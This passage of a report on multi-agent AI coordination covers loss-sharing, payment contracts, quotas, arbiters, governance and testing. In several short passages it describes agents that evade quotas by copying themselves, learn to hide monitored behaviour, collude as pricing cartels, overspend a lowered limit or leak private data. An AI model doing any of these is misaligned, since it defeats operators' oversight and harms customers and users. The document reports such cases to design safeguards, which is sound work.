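People may not always want a shared score, since a passenger wants their own car to arrive soon and may care little about the average car. *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) studies D3C (decentralised, differentiable, dynamic compromise), a method that Gemp and colleagues had developed earlier. Each agent starts with its own loss, a number it tries to keep low, and learns how much of that loss to pass to the other agents. Passing on a loss doesn't reduce the total. An optional penalty keeps the new objectives close to the original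 ones.

In their simplest example, two agents each choose an effort $x$ between 0 and 1. Agent 1's loss is

$$\ell_1 = x_1^2 + (1-x_2)^2,$$

so it loses through its own effort and through its partner's idleness. Agent 2's loss has the same form. An agent that counts only its own loss chooses zero effort, and each loses 1. If they split both losses equally, each chooses an effort of one half, and each loses only 0.5.

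Loss-sharing can't produce every outcome. For instance, it can't get one agent to choose more than one half while the other chooses less. Holmström found the same restriction in teams, where dividing a fixed total limits the incentives it can create. If the agents may also discard part of a loss, every combination of choices becomes possible.

The method also has no effect on agents that already share one objective, because mixing identical losses yields the same loss. In a simple zero-sum game, no fixed way of sharing losses moved the agents closer to the equilibrium.

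Kwon and colleagues also tested D3C on a small road network with four drivers, where an extra road raises the average journey from 65 minutes to 80 because every driver wants to use it. They trained the drivers towards different group goals, such as shorter journeys, more equal journeys or lower emissions. Drivers trained for a goal usually did best on it, but drivers trained for both shorter and more equal journeys had shorter journeys than drivers trained only for shorter ones. Someone still has to choose the group's goal, and the most obvious goal may not work best.

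All of this assumes that the losses are accurate. If the agents belonged to different firms, one could exaggerate its loss to get more help from the others.

### Contracts with payments

Agents can also agree to pay each other. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses the shop's prisoner's dilemma with 4 subtracted from every payoff. Before playing, one agent proposes that whoever behaves aggressively pays the other 1.5. With the shop's original payoffs, this contract changes the table as follows.

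| | Efficiency agent keeps fast delivery | Efficiency agent switches to slow delivery |
|---|---|---|
| **Profit agent leaves fees alone** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Profit agent adds a fee** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

Each agent now does better by showing restraint, whatever the other does. Both have reason to sign the agreement, because without it they would end up with 2 each. Voluntary gifts wouldn't have the same effect, because an agent that had already gained from a fee would have no reason to give the money away.

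Christoffersen and colleagues proved that this works very generally when one agent proposes a contract, the others can veto it, and payments can depend on everything the agents do. Every equilibrium without empty threats then gives the group its highest possible total payoff. The proposer needs to offer the others only what they would get without a deal and keeps the rest, so it gains most when the total is as large as possible.

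The proposer therefore takes the whole gain. In the message model, the agents get 9 each without a contract and could have 36 in total, so the proposer would get 18 and the others 9 each. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't reliably fix this. With two proposers, the agents may not reach the best total, because one may try to strengthen its own position before the next offer.

The researchers tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight learning agents. In one game, agents ate apples that grew only if someone cleaned a river, but cleaning earned nothing. A contract let an agent offer a payment for each piece of rubbish removed. In another game, an ambulance stuck behind other cars lost 100 points per time step, while each car lost only 1. A contract let the ambulance pay the cars to let it through. A simple agreement about who goes first couldn't have achieved this, because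 the cars would have been worse off.

Ordinary training worked poorly in the river game when there were four or eight agents. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore first trained the agents under random contracts, to teach them what each contract was worth, and then trained them to propose and accept contracts. With this method, contracts did at least as well in the three more complex games as one controller running every agent, except in a two-agent game with little conflict to resolve. The comparison somewhat favors contracts, because the controller had to learn over a set of joint actions that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

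The researchers did the hardest part of writing the contracts by choosing which action in each game would trigger a payment, so the agents only had to choose a single number. Enforcement was also perfect, because the program changed the rewards automatically. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) notes that contracts dictating actions are even more burdensome, since agents might have to specify what to do in every situation. But a contract about payments still requires someone to see who added the fee.

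Language models could probably handle more varied contracts than these small learning agents, but they may lose much of the gain to delay, as in Liang and Xu's simulated negotiations. In Yadav and colleagues' revenue game, a bonus for sharing information worked much like a contract. The researchers imposed that bonus, so the result shows that payments can change a model's behaviour, but not that models would negotiate the right payments themselves.

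### Limits on shared resources

A quota avoids most of this bargaining. If the shop allows each agent 2 messages, the total value is 36, however selfish the agents are. But a quota is rigid. In a week when one agent has nothing to send, the other two should send 3 each, yet the quota limits them to 2 and the total falls to 32. Letting agents trade their allowances would fix this but would require more negotiation.

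Quotas look most useful where requests are free, as in Anthropic's job queue. Reid and colleagues suggest that the shared system should ration, price or cap what agents take, and automatically slow them down when total use gets too high. They would hide the exact threshold so that agents can't stay just below it. They doubt voluntary restraint is enough, because agents that hold back lose out to the rest.

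Quotas have good precedent in human institutions. Reid and colleagues cite Elinor Ostrom's work on fisheries, pastures and similar commons, which can last when users are monitored, quotas are enforceable and penalties increase with repeated violations. For AI agents, they list quotas among several controls that "could in principle" work. A direct test would run the job queue with and without a limit per agent and compare how many jobs finish. It should also check whether agents evade the limit by starting copies of themselves. If they do, the quota would have to apply to the operator.

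### A named arbiter

Rationing can't resolve some conflicts. When three agents had to migrate one program to three different languages, somebody had to choose which language to use. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations decide in advance who will arbitrate, what evidence will count, and how long either side will have to cancel a deal.

The evidence is mixed on whether appointing a leader helps agents cooperate. A designated leader helped Paliskara and colleagues' agents share a budget, but a single chief executive made little difference to Anthropic's game-building agents. The game-building agents already had the same goal, so they had few disputes for a chief executive to settle. A better test would repeat the migration experiment with an arbiter and count how often the losing agents accept its ruling.

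A human arbiter may also be too slow, and people who approve hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's workload and planting known errors in the queue to see how many the reviewer catches. An AI arbiter would be faster but might make the same mistakes as the agents. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

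### Telling agents about each other's tasks

The migrating agents mistook conflicting instructions for sabotage, and those that made peace had worked out that the instructions conflicted. Telling each agent about the others' tasks at the start would add only one sentence to its prompt and might prevent much of the fighting. Anthropic's experiment didn't test this, because every group began without the information. Adding the sentence to half of the runs would test it directly.

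Giving agents more information can correct a misunderstanding, but it doesn't change their incentives. The messaging agents would still send 3 messages each even if they knew all three scores. Information helps most when an agent is willing to adapt. For example, the helper agent that Cosentino and colleagues analysed could use what it learned about its partner's target to help the partner reach that target.

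Sharing more information also risks exposing secrets. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment from 2024 or earlier in which language models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting summaries, despite explicit instructions not to. Newer models may do better, but agents can also reveal information indirectly, for instance by explaining why they can't attend a meeting.

### One operator or several?

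Most of these remedies need someone with the power to change scores or enforce payments. The table shows who can change what at each of the three levels of governance in Reid and colleagues' August 2026 report for the Australian government.

| Who governs the agents | What they can change | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Scores, quotas, permissions, which agents run | Working out how the agents affect each other |
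| Several organisations under shared rules | Usage limits, binding payments, arbitrators, shared records | Each organisation can inspect only its own agents |
| No common authority | Its own agent's permissions, voluntary standards | Nobody can enforce a promise |

If the online shop sells through a marketplace, it moves from the first row to the second, and needs the marketplace or the other sellers to agree to changes that affect them. Reid and colleagues advise an organisation whose agent operates on the open internet to assume that any unfamiliar agent may be hostile, and either to restrict what its own agent can do or to deal with agents that meet shared standards.

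Agreements between organisations also need terms that both sides interpret the same way. In one of the report's examples, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share a coffee order for a quantity of 18, due on 03-07-2026. The buyer expects 18 bags on 7 March, while the supplier plans to send 18 crates on 3 July. A contract with automatic penalties would make this mistake worse.

Binding agreements can also commit an operator to something it no longer wants. For example, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on computer hardware, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit during the negotiation. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents confirm their authority just before committing and that marketplaces allow a cooling-off period, although this gives up some of the speed that made agents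 attractive.

Without a common authority, an agent's identity is uncertain. Websites can get free certificates from Let's Encrypt that let browsers verify which site they have reached, but agents have no equally trusted issuer. An agent that breaks a contract could return under another name, which would defeat reputation systems and quotas. Reid and colleagues think a standards body with government funding may be best placed to fix this, but write that none has done so. They identify such gaps for policymakers without recommending particular laws.

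### Checks before and after deployment

An operator can look for conflicts before the agents do damage. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, starting with a few agents and a narrow set of actions in an isolated environment, then adding more. The operator should also introduce faults deliberately, for example by removing an agent, delaying a message or giving two agents contradictory results.

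Organisations that share a platform would ideally test their agents together. If a partner won't take part, an organisation can build stand-ins, such as copies of its own agent, but these may behave quite differently from the partner's agent. Either kind of testing requires many runs, because the number of possible situations grows rapidly with the number of agents, and each test needs many repetitions since two runs from the same starting point can end differently.

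A good test result can also go out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of similar agents. Six months later, it may be competing with dozens for the same scarce slots. They recommend updating the tests regularly and watching for changes in the agent's behaviour.

After deployment, the operator has to monitor patterns that don't show up in any single agent's record, such as several prices rising together or a shared budget running out early. The operator also needs a way to pause agents and restore an earlier state. Reid and colleagues warn against using monitoring results to reward or train the agents, because this could teach them to hide the monitored behavior.

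### The same tools can build a cartel

Many of these remedies help agents make and keep agreements, which is also what a cartel needs. In the kettle market, three sellers could sustain a cartel only if they valued the next round at least 4/7 as much as the present one. A binding contract that fined any seller more than 4 points for selling over 2 kettles would sustain the cartel even if the sellers cared nothing about the future, because cheating gains a seller at most 4 points.

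Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem also applies here, but it guarantees the highest total only for the agents in the game, and the customers aren't among them. Giving the three sellers a shared score would have the same effect as merging them. Whether a quota helps customers also depends on who sets it. A limit of 2 messages protects the shop's customer from clutter, but sellers who agreed among themselves on a limit of 2 kettles would be forming a cartel.

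More information can also help sellers collude. In Keppo and colleagues' simulations, prices were lower when one seller had less data on its rival. The shop therefore has good reason to let its warehouse and delivery agents share their plans, but to keep its pricing agent from exchanging plans with a competitor's.

Firms may not adopt such safeguards voluntarily, because they profit when their selling agents collude. Reid and colleagues therefore want a marketplace's shared rules to require monitoring, and the marketplace itself to watch for matching price changes and suspend the agents involved. They also suggest limiting agents to structured messages, which leave less room to propose collusion. This limit would also make honest coordination harder, and it wouldn't stop sellers from colluding just by watching each other's prices.

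Changing the scores after agents have begun colluding may not stop them. In Cahyono's experiment, collusion often continued after it stopped being rewarded, so an operator that discovers it may also have to clear the agents' memories.
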